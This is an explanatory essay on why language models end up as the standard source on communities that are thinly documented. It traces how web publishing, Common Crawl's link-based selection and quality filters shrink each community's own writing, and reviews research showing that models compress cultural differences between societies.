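# How language models become the standard source on communities they barely observe

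## What it means for a language model to describe a community it barely observes

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them, and many people now use them as they once used an encyclopedia, including to find out how other people live. Developers train the models on text, which includes plenty about societies that have produced a lot of writing. A community is barely observed when the training text contains little about it, or little that its own members wrote. This is the case for many smaller communities, which have produced little writing or have been described mostly by visitors, but a model will usually still describe them when asked.

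A student might ask a chatbot what happens when a man in the Trobriand Islands, a group of coral islands off the eastern end of New Guinea, receives a kula necklace. The kula is a system of exchange that carries shell necklaces and armbands from island to island. The chatbot will probably answer that necklaces travel round the ring of islands in one direction and armbands in the other. It will add that the man keeps his necklace for a while, then passes it on to a partner, and that his reputation grows with the pieces that go through his hands. Much of this textbook account goes back to one book, *Argonauts of the Western Pacific*, which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski published in 1922 after living on the islands.

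### How the answer gets made

Training is the first step between that book and the student's screen. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and have a program containing billions of adjustable numbers predict it piece by piece. Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. Software then checks which fragment came next and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the program would give that fragment a higher probability. The penalty for each guess is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave the correct fragment. It is zero if the program was certain of that fragment and very large if the program had almost ruled it out. The penalty measures how well the guesses match the text, but not how accurately the text describes the islands.

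After a vast number of such corrections, the program can continue almost any text and state many facts, though nobody wrote it an entry on the kula. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone, without looking anything up. The term comes from "parameters", the technical name for the adjustable numbers. Training tends to leave a firm trace of a fact in these numbers when thousands of web pages repeat it, but may leave no trace of something an islander mentioned once in a church newsletter.

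Developers then post-train the model, tuning it toward answers that people, or other models acting as graders, prefer. The tidy paragraphs come largely from this stage. Post-training can also teach a model to admit ignorance, but a grader who has never visited the Trobriands can judge whether an answer is clear and polite much more easily than whether it is true.

Many chatbots use retrieval, which means the system searches the web or another store of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the user's question. That helps if a Trobriand Islander has put an essay about the kula online and the search ranks it highly. If the top results are a cruise company's page and two summaries of Malinowski, the answer will be based on those.

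The model never has direct contact with the islanders. Malinowski may have misunderstood things, but he could go back the next morning and ask again. A model has access only to what somebody wrote down, photographed or taped, somebody else digitized, and a developer then kept. The record is all the text about a community that a model can draw on, in training or by search. Coverage is how much of the community's life, and of the variation within it, the record contains.

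In the last step of that chain, developers run automatic filters to remove unwanted text before training. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited such filters and found that all of them flagged too much content about marginalized groups, especially mentions of transgender people and women and content about Central America. Human evaluators would have kept most of what the filters removed. So even a community that has written about itself can have little of that writing left when training begins.

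### The default describer

A group's default describer is the source that most people consult first, and often the only one they consult, to learn what the group is like. A language model becomes the default describer of a barely observed community when the record of that community is thin, the model is widely used, and readers can't tell from its answers that the record is thin.

The problem arises only when the record is thin, the model is widely used, and its account carries no plain warning. A thin record alone is ordinary, since most villages that have ever existed have one. Wide use does limited damage where the record is thick, because a reader who gets a silly account of French weddings has probably seen a French film or knows somebody French. A plain warning changes what a reader can do with a thin account, even if the account itself stays the same. Surveys and experiments are needed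 to establish how many people use models this way and how far they trust them.

The missing warning matters because most readers won't look for a text's limits if they aren't stated in it. In *Works and Lives* (1988), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described the impatience that met any interest in how anthropologists write ethnographies, their accounts of a people. On this view, readers want to know about the Tikopians and the Tallensi, which is reasonable, and the narrative strategies of the people who described them seem irrelevant.

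### Wrong, or in the way

People object to such descriptions on two grounds that are easy to confuse. One is that the description is wrong. For example, it might have the necklaces the wrong way round, or present a custom as current when people gave it up decades ago. The other is that the description replaces the account the community would give of itself, which can happen even when every sentence is right. Better data would help with the first problem but may not help with the second, and could even make it worse, since a more accurate chatbot gives a student less reason to look further.

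The clearest case of the displacement complaint predates chatbots. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote semi-fictional, first-person accounts of Indigenous women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over", and Cameron agreed. An editor's note to *Nobody Home* (1990), by the Stó:lō writer Lee Maracle, quotes Maracle as saying, "If Anne takes up that space there is no room for us at all." Lenore Keeshig-Tobias made the same point in a 1990 newspaper article, *Stop Stealing Native Stories*, when, according to Broadview Press, many Indigenous writers could not get into publishing at all. Opponents called the demand censorship.

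This argument seems to apply less directly to chatbots because it depends on scarcity. A publisher has a limited number of slots a year, and a chatbot doesn't use up any of them. The student with the necklace question probably wouldn't have written to an islander anyway. Displacement therefore depends partly on where readers would have gone otherwise, which is an empirical question. But readers' curiosity is limited too, and a satisfying answer can leave them with no wish to look further.

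In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff starts from the Cameron case and argues that speaking *about* people is hard to separate from speaking *for* them, because anyone who describes a group's situation also represents its needs, its aims and who its members are. A speaker's social position affects what the words mean and how listeners take them, so good research is necessary but not sufficient for speaking well about others. The problem in Cameron's case was the effects of the books, though nobody questioned Cameron's intentions. Alcoff's central test also concerns effects, and involves looking at where words end up and what they do there.

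Alcoff does not conclude that outsiders should keep quiet. In one of the essay's opening anecdotes, an eminent theorist is asked to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He declines to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives because he is a white man, and lectures on architecture instead. Silence leaves what people already say unchallenged, and often only privileged people are free to withdraw. A disclaimer doesn't settle much either, because a speaker who merely announces a social position leaves listeners to work out what difference it makes. Following the theorist Gayatri Spivak, Alcoff prefers speaking *with* people where possible.

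It is also unclear who can give "the community's own account," so replacing the chatbot with one designated insider would leave much of the problem in place. Rigoberta Menchú, the Quiché activist, told the world about massacres in Guatemala on behalf of her own people and 33 other Indigenous communities with different languages and customs, and Alcoff thinks the result was worth the risk. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom outsiders treat as a group's spokesperson although neither they nor the group accept the role, sometimes despite their continuing protests. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls talking with someone who felt bound to defer to him about an experience neither of them had had.

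The other half of the philosophical background is Miranda Fricker's work on two kinds of injustice. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, opens with an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and the fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. Hermeneutical injustice arises earlier, when a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their own experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women struggled to understand what was happening to them at work, let alone tell others.

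Neither idea fits the student perfectly. The student didn't disbelieve any islander, because none spoke. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) extends testimonial injustice to models that downrank, mistranslate or fail to recognize contributions in less dominant languages. This seems fair for retrieval, where ranking decides whose documents are considered, but it is more of a stretch for training. Hermeneutical injustice comes closer, because if outsiders supplied all the ready-made terms for the kula, an islander who wants to explain it abroad has to start from those terms. The idea Fricker started from fits best. In *An interview with Miranda Fricker* (2018), she recalls becoming convinced that some kind of injustice occurs when a more powerful group's perspective eclipses another's. That is almost exactly the displacement complaint, and it doesn't require the eclipsing perspective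 to be false.

### Older describers

Standard sources on small communities existed long before computers. Colonial officials counted and classified their subjects. In 1901 the British census of India tried to rank castes by social standing, and groups that disliked their rank sent in petitions, so the description was already affecting the people it described. Guidebooks described what visitors would notice. Encyclopedias summarized a whole people in a column or two, usually from books by outsiders.

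Ethnographers worked far more carefully, and they had to persuade readers that they had been there. In *On Ethnographic Authority* (1983), the historian of anthropology James Clifford compares two frontispieces. The one in Malinowski's *Argonauts* is a photograph of the event the student asked about. A shell necklace is being offered to a Trobriand chief at the door of his house while six youths bow in a row, and Clifford points out that one of them is looking at the camera. The other frontispiece, from an eighteenth-century work by the Jesuit Joseph-François Lafitau, is an engraving of a writer at a desk, who transcribes and doesn't claim to have seen anything. A language model is in the same position as Lafitau's writer, though its prose can sound like an eyewitness account, as Malinowski's does.

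By the 1980s anthropologists were arguing openly about this authority. *Writing Culture* (1986), a collection edited by Clifford and George Marcus, declared that Western writers no longer portrayed non-Western peoples with unchallenged authority. It asked whether Margaret Mead had been simply wrong about Samoa or had told a partial truth that reflected the concerns of the time. According to another Clifford essay, as summarized in Langer's *Introduction to Clifford*, many informants could by then read and write, so the ethnographer was no longer the only one writing about their culture.

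Critics could have this argument because the books held still. Mead's book on Samoa has an author, a date and page numbers, and anyone who disagrees can say which sentence is false. A chatbot composes its paragraph for one reader, words it differently for the next, and usually names no author. There is no edition to correct. Wikipedia also covers nearly every group without a byline, but each article has a public history of who changed what. What seems new about language models is the combination: one system answers on every group, on demand, whatever the question, and leaves no common text to dispute. Maracle had a complaint about European theorizing that fits this uncomfortably well. When theorists leave themselves out of their abstractions, "no one need own the model if it fails." (Maracle meant a theoretical model.)

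*Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to women who disclose coercive control, argues that a language model can misrecognize people at scale without anyone transmitting the misrecognition. Fricker's account of power already allowed for harm without a culprit. Her example is a group that tends not to vote although nobody in particular keeps its members away. Outsiders also described communities long before language models did. An article in the United Nations' *UN Chronicle* (2026) observes that outsiders have long studied and governed Indigenous peoples' lands, knowledge, languages and bodies, and that AI risks repeating the pattern.

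### Omission and simplification

Researchers call the resulting harm erasure. It can happen through omission, which leaves a culture out altogether, or simplification, which reduces it to a few traits. The *UN Chronicle* article gives an example of simplification. Someone who asks an AI for a picture of Indigenous people will likely get something like a travel brochure, with feathered headpieces and beadwork, even though there are more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities.

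These definitions describe what erasure looks like but not how to establish that it has happened. Omission alone isn't enough, since any finite answer leaves nearly everything out. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds such systems). They define erasure as a *de-emphasis* of some *target* in an *object of analysis*, such as a model's answer, that ought to reflect some *base knowledge*. They compare that answer with an *alternative* that does less to reproduce certain *background conditions*, which are social or historical patterns one judges undesirable to repeat. Their worked example is a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The alternative is "police officers shot and killed him", and the background condition is the news media's habit of playing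 down police violence.

The headdresses draw attention away from the variety among Indigenous peoples. This fits Liu and colleagues' scheme, in which something can be erased by adding emphasis or even falsehoods, as well as by removing it. Omission and simplification then both seem to lead to erasure.

Under this definition, researchers must also say what a better answer would be, but Liu and colleagues find that they rarely do. One test of "geographic erasure" compares how likely a model is to complete "I am from" with a given country to that country's share of the world's English speakers. It is unclear why those two numbers should match. Measuring erasure by how little culture appears in descriptions of poorer countries seems to assume that every country's description should contain the same amount.

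Base knowledge is the hard component for a barely observed community. A translation cannot erase what the original never contained. Liu and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose chatbot trained only on English is different, because its users may still expect it to reflect what people have written in other languages. It is less clear how to treat a Trobriand custom that nobody has written down in any language. On their account, the answer depends on what people expect of the system, and a program that answers questions about everyone encourages people to expect a great deal. Some gaps are also deliberate. The *UN Chronicle* article insists that communities should share some knowledge only under their own rules and that some should never be digitized. Leaving such knowledge out wrongs nobody, but the student reading about the necklace cannot tell a deliberate gap from any other.

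## Who wrote the text that models learn from, and who is missing

The record of a small community shrinks at every stage before it reaches a model, from the writing to the developers' filters. There is reason to think that each stage loses more of what the community's own members wrote.

### Who does the writing

For many small societies, the earliest written sources come from missionaries and colonial officials. Methodist missionaries were working in the Trobriands some twenty years before Malinowski arrived. Missionaries generally wanted converts, so they produced grammars, scripture and reports on the practices they hoped to end. Officials counted households and noted disputes to help them collect taxes and keep order. In many small languages, the longest text is still a translation of the New Testament. Such a language can appear in a word count even though the text describes first-century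 Palestine rather than the people who speak the language.

Developers usually add Wikipedia to the training text because they consider it good writing. The geographer Mark Graham and colleagues mapped the origins of Wikipedia edits in 2015 and found that editors in poorer regions tended to write about richer regions rather than their own. This left more of the writing about poorer places to outsiders, and may still do so.

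Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to work out who ran them. Organizations ran about three quarters of the sites, and most of the sites whose location the researchers could identify were American or British. Cruise companies and aid agencies may well describe a Pacific island on the English-language web more often than islanders do, but the researchers did not study whom the sites described.

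### What reaches the web

English is the language of 49.5 percent of websites, followed by Spanish with 6.0 percent and German with 5.9, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (August 2026). Many developers work from a copy of the web made by Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has collected pages since 2008 and gives them away. More than 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl.

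Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a Cornell researcher, writes in Aeon's *Holes in the web* (2025) that English makes up 44 percent of Common Crawl and Hindi 0.2 percent. Tamil, Dennison's mother tongue, has more than 86 million speakers but makes up only 0.04 percent. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of the August 2026 crawl statistics, lists Amharic at 0.0046 percent of pages and Cherokee at 0.0000 percent. Amharic's share is about 100,000 pages, for some 35 million native speakers.

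These figures cover only the languages the software can recognize. Common Crawl's detector can identify 160, according to its engineer Thom Vaughan, out of about 7,000 worldwide. It will almost certainly mislabel a page in Kilivila, the Trobrianders' language, or leave it unlabeled.

Developers then increase the share of English further. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that training datasets that are public or described are often at least 90 percent English. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek's, learn from large amounts of both English and Chinese.

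Text is harder to count by place than by language. Pages on African country domains, such as Kenya's .ke, made up 0.61 percent of the 2026 crawls, according to Common Crawl, up from 0.03 percent in 2009. European domains had 29.7 percent. But nearly 45 percent of pages are on .com and .net, which people anywhere can use. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of filtered Common Crawl text, and succeeded for only 25.6 percent. They used web addresses and warn that their labels do not locate authors. One of their examples is an Egyptian recipe in Arabic that has a .com address and comes from a French server. Counts like these don't show how much of the text about the Trobriands is by Trobriand Islanders.

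### How the crawler chooses

A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. It can't copy everything, so somebody has to decide which pages come first. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. Since 2017 the organization has almost entirely automated the choice with a measure called harmonic centrality:

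H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Suppose three sites link to a Trobriand school's website, and ten others link to those three but nobody links to the ten. The school scores 3 + 10/2 = 8. A travel site with 2,000 direct links and 50,000 more sites at two steps scores at least 27,000. (These numbers are invented.)

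Under this formula, a single link from a hub would give the school at least half the hub's score, because any site that reaches the hub in d steps can reach the school in d + 1, and 1/(d + 1) is never less than half of 1/d. A site stays at the bottom when the sites linking to it are as obscure as it is, which is probably the usual situation for a cluster of village, parish and clan pages.

Common Crawl is more likely to visit domains with higher scores, and it takes more pages from them. Baack concludes that content from digitally marginalized communities is less likely to be included. Common Crawl's director defended the approach by saying that a crawl ten times as large would reach more low-ranked pages and collect more junk. This is probably true because spam sites are also obscure, but the scoring formula can't distinguish them from a parish newsletter.

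Common Crawl also rarely collects PDFs, a common format for newsletters and school booklets. Facebook blocks its crawler, so Common Crawl misses most of the writing of communities that write mainly there. The organization is trying to widen its reach, and Vaughan reports that 67 volunteers had helped add over 4,700 web addresses in languages other than English to its list of starting points. One starting point can lead to many pages, but Common Crawl says its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their training data.

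Leaving out obscure sites may make models worse in general. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, trained small models on different mixtures of well-connected and poorly connected sites. The poorly connected sites improved results on factual and commonsense tasks. An even mixture averaged 41.4 percent across 23 tasks, against 39.8 percent for a random sample. However, they measured connection differently, and Common Crawl had already reached even their most obscure sites.

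### What the filters keep

Raw crawl text is full of menus, error messages and pornography, so developers filter it heavily, often sorting it by language first. For *CommonLID* (2026), more than eighty annotators labeled web text in 109 languages, and the researchers found that language-detection software still does badly on many of them. Lucy and colleagues found that such software can also remove English pages from regions where English isn't the main language, because it treats each page as having only one language.

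Next, a small model called a quality classifier scores each page. Some classifiers measure how closely a page resembles text that the developers consider good. For one well-known collection, that meant pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), such filters tend to favor writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

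Newer classifiers score pages for educational value, but style still affects the result. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web texts in the style of Wikipedia and preserve the information. The average score from one widely used classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale that runs to 5. Across three classifiers, roughly 5 to 7 percent of texts went from rejected to accepted. An elder's first-person story about a feast would probably score higher if someone else rewrote it in an encyclopedic style.

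More reassuringly, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that extending an English quality classifier to other languages does not in itself add regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the underlying language representations are unbiased. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's findings give reason to doubt that this condition holds.

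The measured differences by region are smaller than all this might suggest. One common set of filtering rules removed 26 percent of the pages that Lucy and colleagues linked to Northern Europe, 30 percent for Southern Asia and 31 percent for Eastern Asia. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on text that named people. A filter based on similarity to Wikipedia removed 17.2 percent of the text about men from formerly colonized countries and their diasporas, compared with 15.1 percent for Western men. For women, the figures were 11.2 and 12.7 percent. Everyone they counted had an entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, so the test shows little about ordinary villagers.

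*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the audit behind the earlier point about Central America, found that one list of banned words flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. However, the researchers calculated this rate only among sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and they included regions with as few as 50 sentences. Two other filters flagged 8.1 and 0.4 percent of the same sentences. The audit also tested three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and these flagged between 65.9 and 98.7 percent. So the bias varies a lot between systems, but it isn't confined to word lists.

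Most of this evidence comes from public collections and filters that researchers could rebuild. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to disclose their filtering methods.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 10,000 documents about a community, on paper or in digital form, and its members wrote 4,000 of them. Every number in the table is invented.

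| Stage | Documents left | By members | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists somewhere | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| On the open web | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Copied by the crawler | 1,750 | 250 | 14% |
| Past the language filter | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| Past the quality filter | 735 | 60 | 8% |

Half of the outsiders' documents reach the open web, compared with a quarter of the members'. The crawler then copies half of the outsiders' documents that are online and a quarter of the members'. Of the copied documents, the language filter keeps 90 percent of the outsiders' and 60 percent of the members'. The quality filter then keeps 50 percent of the outsiders' remaining documents and 40 percent of the members'. After all four stages, 11.25 percent of the outsiders' documents and 1.5 percent of the members' are left, although nobody at any stage set out to exclude members.

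If the quality filter had treated both groups equally, the members' final share would have been 10 percent instead of 8. Evidence suggests that filters usually have modest regional effects. If so, most of the underrepresentation arises earlier, when people publish and when crawlers select pages. Researchers concentrate on filters partly because they are easy to test.

### How often a fact has to appear

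The model may still learn nothing from a document that gets through all of this. Suppose 400 of the 735 documents describe the community's best-known ceremony and three explain how families settle a quarrel over a garden. The model will probably learn about the ceremony, but whether it learns anything about the quarrels depends on more than how many documents cover them.

The best-known studies of how training data affects what models recall date from 2023. In one, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions far more accurately when many training documents were relevant to the answer. Those models were much weaker than today's and had no web search, so the 2023 numbers are a poor guide to what a 2026 model can recall, but the general pattern is still plausible.

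There doesn't seem to be a fixed number of times something must appear in training before a model learns it. Biderman and colleagues review evidence that models can reliably combine a concept with others only if it appeared in varied contexts during training, and that text seen late in training has more influence than text seen early. Three families' accounts of three different quarrels might therefore help a model more than thirty copies of one paragraph, but communities with little written about them rarely have either varied accounts or many copies.

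Tests of how well models recall facts about different places mostly compare whole countries. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes one test in which models made far more errors about the economic statistics of poorer countries, and another in which they recalled events in the United States better than events in Brazil or France. The researchers think sparse training data are the likely cause, and they cite an audit in which South American material averaged less than 0.2 percent of text, speech and video datasets. France isn't poor, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. The country results probably understate the problem for small communities, because a village usually has no newspaper or statistics office.

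Researchers lack even the data to test language models on many countries. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of the datasets that language researchers use, found that 39 of 197 countries had no dataset explicitly attributed to them.

Models can also underrepresent rare facts when they answer. Dennison gives the example of training text in which 60 percent of the mentions of a favorite food are pizza, 30 percent pasta and 10 percent biryani. A model asked for a favorite food 100 times may answer "pizza" more than 60 times and "biryani" hardly ever, because it tends to overproduce the most likely answer.

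### Dennison on oral and local knowledge

Dennison worries more about knowledge that people hold in memory and practice, often in a language that models handle badly, than about existing text. Dennison's Aeon essay cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, which found that more than 75 percent of the 12,495 recorded uses were each known in only one local language.

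Most of Dennison's own cases come from India. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives traditional building methods, could not learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died. In Bengaluru, a community called the Neerugantis managed a network of lakes for centuries. They shared out the water, cleared silt and advised farmers on what to plant in a dry year. The city then turned to distant dams and boreholes, and many Neerugantis found other work. People who restore the lakes today ask the elders for advice because hardly any of their knowledge is written down.

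Two other cases show that writing knowledge down may not be enough. SEVA, an organization founded by Perumal Vivekanandan, has documented more than 8,600 local farming and livestock practices, village by village. Funders ask whether the practices are scientifically valid. Universities have little incentive to test them, and some suggest that SEVA pay for the tests itself, which it can't do without funders. Dennison also spoke with a senior leader behind a farming chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. The chatbot relies mostly on government advice and research literature, and leaves out local practices that might work. The developers know this, but an official source is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

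Dennison takes seriously the obvious objection that some of this knowledge is false. The essay opens with Dennison's father, who had a tumor on his tongue, avoided surgery and secretly took an herbal remedy from a practitioner of Siddha medicine, a South Indian tradition. The tumor disappeared, but Dennison still doubts that the herbs cured it.

But the objection applies only to some questions. If somebody asks a chatbot what shrinks tumors, it should not recommend an untested oil. If somebody asks how people in a Tamil village treat illness, an answer that omits Siddha practitioners is wrong even if none of their remedies works. The second kind of question matters more for a source that describes communities. The farming chatbot's rule of using only validated advice may be sensible for crops, but an ethnography that followed it would omit practices it should describe.

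### Three reasons for a gap

Dennison expects developers to reply that this is just a data problem, which more varied sources would solve. The strength of that reply depends on why the knowledge is missing.

Some of this knowledge was never recorded. Crawlers can't collect the Neerugantis' advice until the elders agree to explain it, in their own language, to someone who records it. This takes money and time, and sometimes there isn't time, as with the brick.

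Other knowledge has been recorded but not collected. It might be in a mission archive that nobody has scanned, on a Facebook page, in a PDF or on a website with no useful links. SEVA's notes could also be in this group, if they haven't reached the training text. The developers' reply works best for this kind of knowledge. Better crawling, scanning and language detection would help collect it, as would paying local organizations for their material.

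Some gaps are deliberate, as the *UN Chronicle* article insists they should be. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University in Canada, also mentions deliberately private knowledge in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026). *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) points to Indigenous-led principles under which communities decide what happens to their own data. More data can't be the solution if a community has decided that a ceremony is for initiates only.

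The record can also already contain knowledge that a community withholds. In 1899 Baldwin Spencer and Frank Gillen published a book with descriptions and photographs of ceremonies in central Australia that the Arrernte keep from the uninitiated. The book is out of copyright and easy to find online, so a model may well have learned from it. A record without this material might be better for the Arrernte.

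## How a model fills the gaps, and how far its estimates miss

A language model usually answers a question about a community even when its training text contains little about it. The model always has a most likely continuation, whether it was trained on a million pages about that community or three. That continuation could be an admission of ignorance, but training and testing tend to reward guessing. When there is hardly any text about the community, the guess has to draw on text about other groups.

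### Borrowing from better-documented groups

A model uses the same adjustable numbers to produce sentences about the Trobriands, Samoa and Belgium, so training on text about one group also shifts its predictions about the others. This is mostly useful. People in a village that nobody has described probably eat an evening meal and bury their dead, and a model that applies these patterns from other villages will predict text about this one better than a model that doesn't. But the model's sentence about the evening meal looks the same whether it is based on evidence from that village or from many others.

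In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced such borrowing to the training text. They used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training data anyone can search, and had it finish sentences about what a neighbor of a given nationality was probably eating or wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. They then checked whether the training documents tied each food or garment to one culture much more closely than to the others.

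The model had learned no garments as belonging to 65 of the 110 cultures, but only 13 cultures had no foods. It had generally learned more items for cultures that appeared in more documents. Generic items such as shirts and jeans made up 91 percent of the clothing responses, and generic items such as chicken and rice made up 79 percent of the food responses. Foods the model had learned as belonging to the culture made up 42 percent of the food responses for Mexico and none for Trinidad.

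The model also attributed items from one culture to another. It sometimes described South Koreans wearing kimonos, which are Japanese, and Chileans eating churrasco, which the training text associated with Brazil. The better documented a culture was, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures.

Some of these results are less bad than they sound. Pakistanis do eat biryani, which Li and colleagues count as borrowed from India, and a shirt is a plausible thing for a neighbor from Trinidad to be wearing. OLMo-7B is also far weaker than today's chatbots. The kimono is more worrying because it is specific enough that a reader could mistake it for knowledge.

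### Shrinkage

Statisticians do something similar on purpose when they have little data about a group, for example to estimate poverty rates in small counties. The method is called shrinkage, and it mixes the group's own average with the average over all groups:

estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of observations from the group, and k sets how many observations are needed for the group's own mean to count for half. k should be large when members of the same group differ a lot from one another but the groups differ little.

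Suppose the members of a group rate some behavior at 1.5 on average, the overall mean is 0, and k is 20. With five observations, w is 5/25, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.3. With 500 observations, w is about 0.96 and the estimate is 1.44. If a second group has a mean of −1.5 and also has five observations, its estimate is −0.3. With five observations of each group, the estimated difference between them is therefore 0.6 points, while the real difference is 3. Compression is the error of estimating differences between groups as smaller than they are.

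Statisticians use shrinkage because it reduces the average error over many groups. But it increases the error for groups that are both unusual and poorly observed, like the two in the example. A statistician would normally publish n, or a margin of error, next to the estimate of 0.3.

The formula is only an analogy. Nobody has shown that language models compute anything like it, and a kimono in Seoul isn't an average of anything. If a model does pull its answers toward some center, that center probably reflects whoever wrote the most text rather than the average of humanity. But the analogy implies that models will make societies look too much alike, and researchers can test that.

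### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this against a survey published as *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. In the survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as arguing, kissing and reading the newspaper, are in ten situations, for a total of 150 scenarios. They answered in local languages on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

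Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating that people from each society would give each scenario, asking every question five times. After testing GPT-5, they preregistered two predictions, one of which was that the models would underestimate the differences between societies. They confirmed both predictions in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
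|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The first column of numbers measures compression. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's 90 estimates, which measures how far apart it placed the societies, by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A value of 1 would mean that the model's estimates were as spread out as the survey averages. All four models' estimates were less than half as spread out.

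The next column shows how well the models distinguished societies that are stricter about a given scenario from those that are more permissive. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no match. Depending on the model, 49 to 66 percent of scenarios had correlations below 0.30. The survey averages contain some sampling noise, but correcting for it raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the spread only to between 47 and 54 percent.

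The last column looks much better. It compares the 150 scenarios within one society, so a model gets credit for rating laughter as more suitable at a party than at a funeral. People across cultures mostly agree on such things, as *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* also reports, so the same ratings work for most places. A reader who checks a chatbot's account of one country will therefore find it mostly sensible, and may not notice that its account of another country is nearly the same.

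Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the scenarios more widely than the respondents did, so they weren't simply giving cautious numbers. They also rarely declined to answer. GPT-5 refused 195 times in about 83,000 calls, and the other three always gave a number, although the instructions told them to write only the estimate.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of a society's respondents were students. To check whether this explained the poor match, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students specifically. The correlation with the students' own ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt just said "people".

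A deeper objection is that national averages don't capture culture. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) argues that most tests of AI rely on narrow definitions and static snapshots, and miss how practices take on meaning in a particular context. A rating of how appropriate it is to bargain in a restaurant leaves out nearly everything an ethnographer would want to know, but a model that can't estimate the rating is unlikely to get the context right.

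### Which differences the models recover

The four models largely agreed on which behaviors were easy to estimate. GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The size of the real differences alone doesn't explain this ordering. The models did best on behaviors that critics would call vulgar rather than inconsiderate or senseless, which confirmed the other prediction that Eriksson and colleagues had registered.

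They tentatively suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior than about other differences. Guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public, but few mention local views on reading a newspaper at a party. The evidence is limited to fifteen behaviors, but it fits a written record that favors what people think is worth writing down. Much of daily life in a small community consists of ordinary behavior, such as talking, that people may not think to record.

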